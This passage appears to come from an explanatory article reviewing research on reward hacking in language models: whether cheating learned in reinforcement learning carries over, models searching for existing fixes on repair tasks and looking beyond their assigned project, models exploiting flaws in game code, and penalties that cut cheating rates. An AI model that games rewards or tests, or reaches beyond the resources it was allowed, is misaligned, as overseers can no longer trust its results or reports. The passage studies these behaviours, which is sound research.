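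The two models had become about equally able to find new exploits, so the difference was in what they did unprompted. EleutherAI had also found that Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly in reinforcement learning, and suspects that both observations have the same cause. Qwen3-8B also ended with the lowest hacking rate of Khalifa and colleagues' three models, but that rate was still 17 percent.

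### Whether restraint carries over too

There is much less evidence for the reverse, that a model which never profited from cheating in training won't cheat elsewhere when it has the chance. A model may avoid cheating in an environment without exploitable flaws simply because it can't cheat there. In that case, its developers learn little about what it would do in an environment that has such flaws.

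Gui gave nine models 20 hard repair tasks from three large software projects, with three attempts at each. He had removed every trace of the later repairs and blocked internet access, but nearly all the models still searched for existing solutions, mostly on the harder tasks. Some looked well outside the project they were supposed to repair. MiMo-V2.6-Flash also searched, despite the cleaning that Xiaomi describes. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged behaviour was inspecting installed software, which Gui considers a normal part of that task.

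Gui thinks the models learned to search in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but he didn't train any models to test it, and a model may also have learned to search for newer code from human programmers. Either way, his results mean that a low rate of successful hacking in a clean environment doesn't show that the model has stopped trying.

A model that ignores one opportunity to cheat may still take another. In the full set of games that Roth and colleagues used, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B never opened the hidden solution. But when the game's code contained a flaw, they exploited it in 28, 40 and 36 percent of their runs, respectively.

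Khalifa and colleagues penalised Qwen2.5-7B for cheating in the arithmetic game. A real solution earned a reward of 1, a failure earned 0, and cheating earned 1 − p, where p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even with the largest penalty, cheating earned 0.25, so it had a higher expected reward than honest attempts on any problem the model could solve less than a quarter of the time. The penalties nevertheless reduced cheating in the game to below 20 percent, and the model kept improving at the arithmetic.

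Larger penalties also reduced cheating in environments where no penalty had applied. The rate on HumanEval fell from 38 to 15 percent, and on a harder set of programming problems from 14 to 3 percent. But 15 percent is still about five times the model's rate on HumanEval before this training. The rates may also have fallen only because a penalised model practised cheating less and so had less of a habit to carry over. Testing whether restraint itself transfers would require taking a model that already cheats in two environments, penalising cheating in one, and measuring it in the other.
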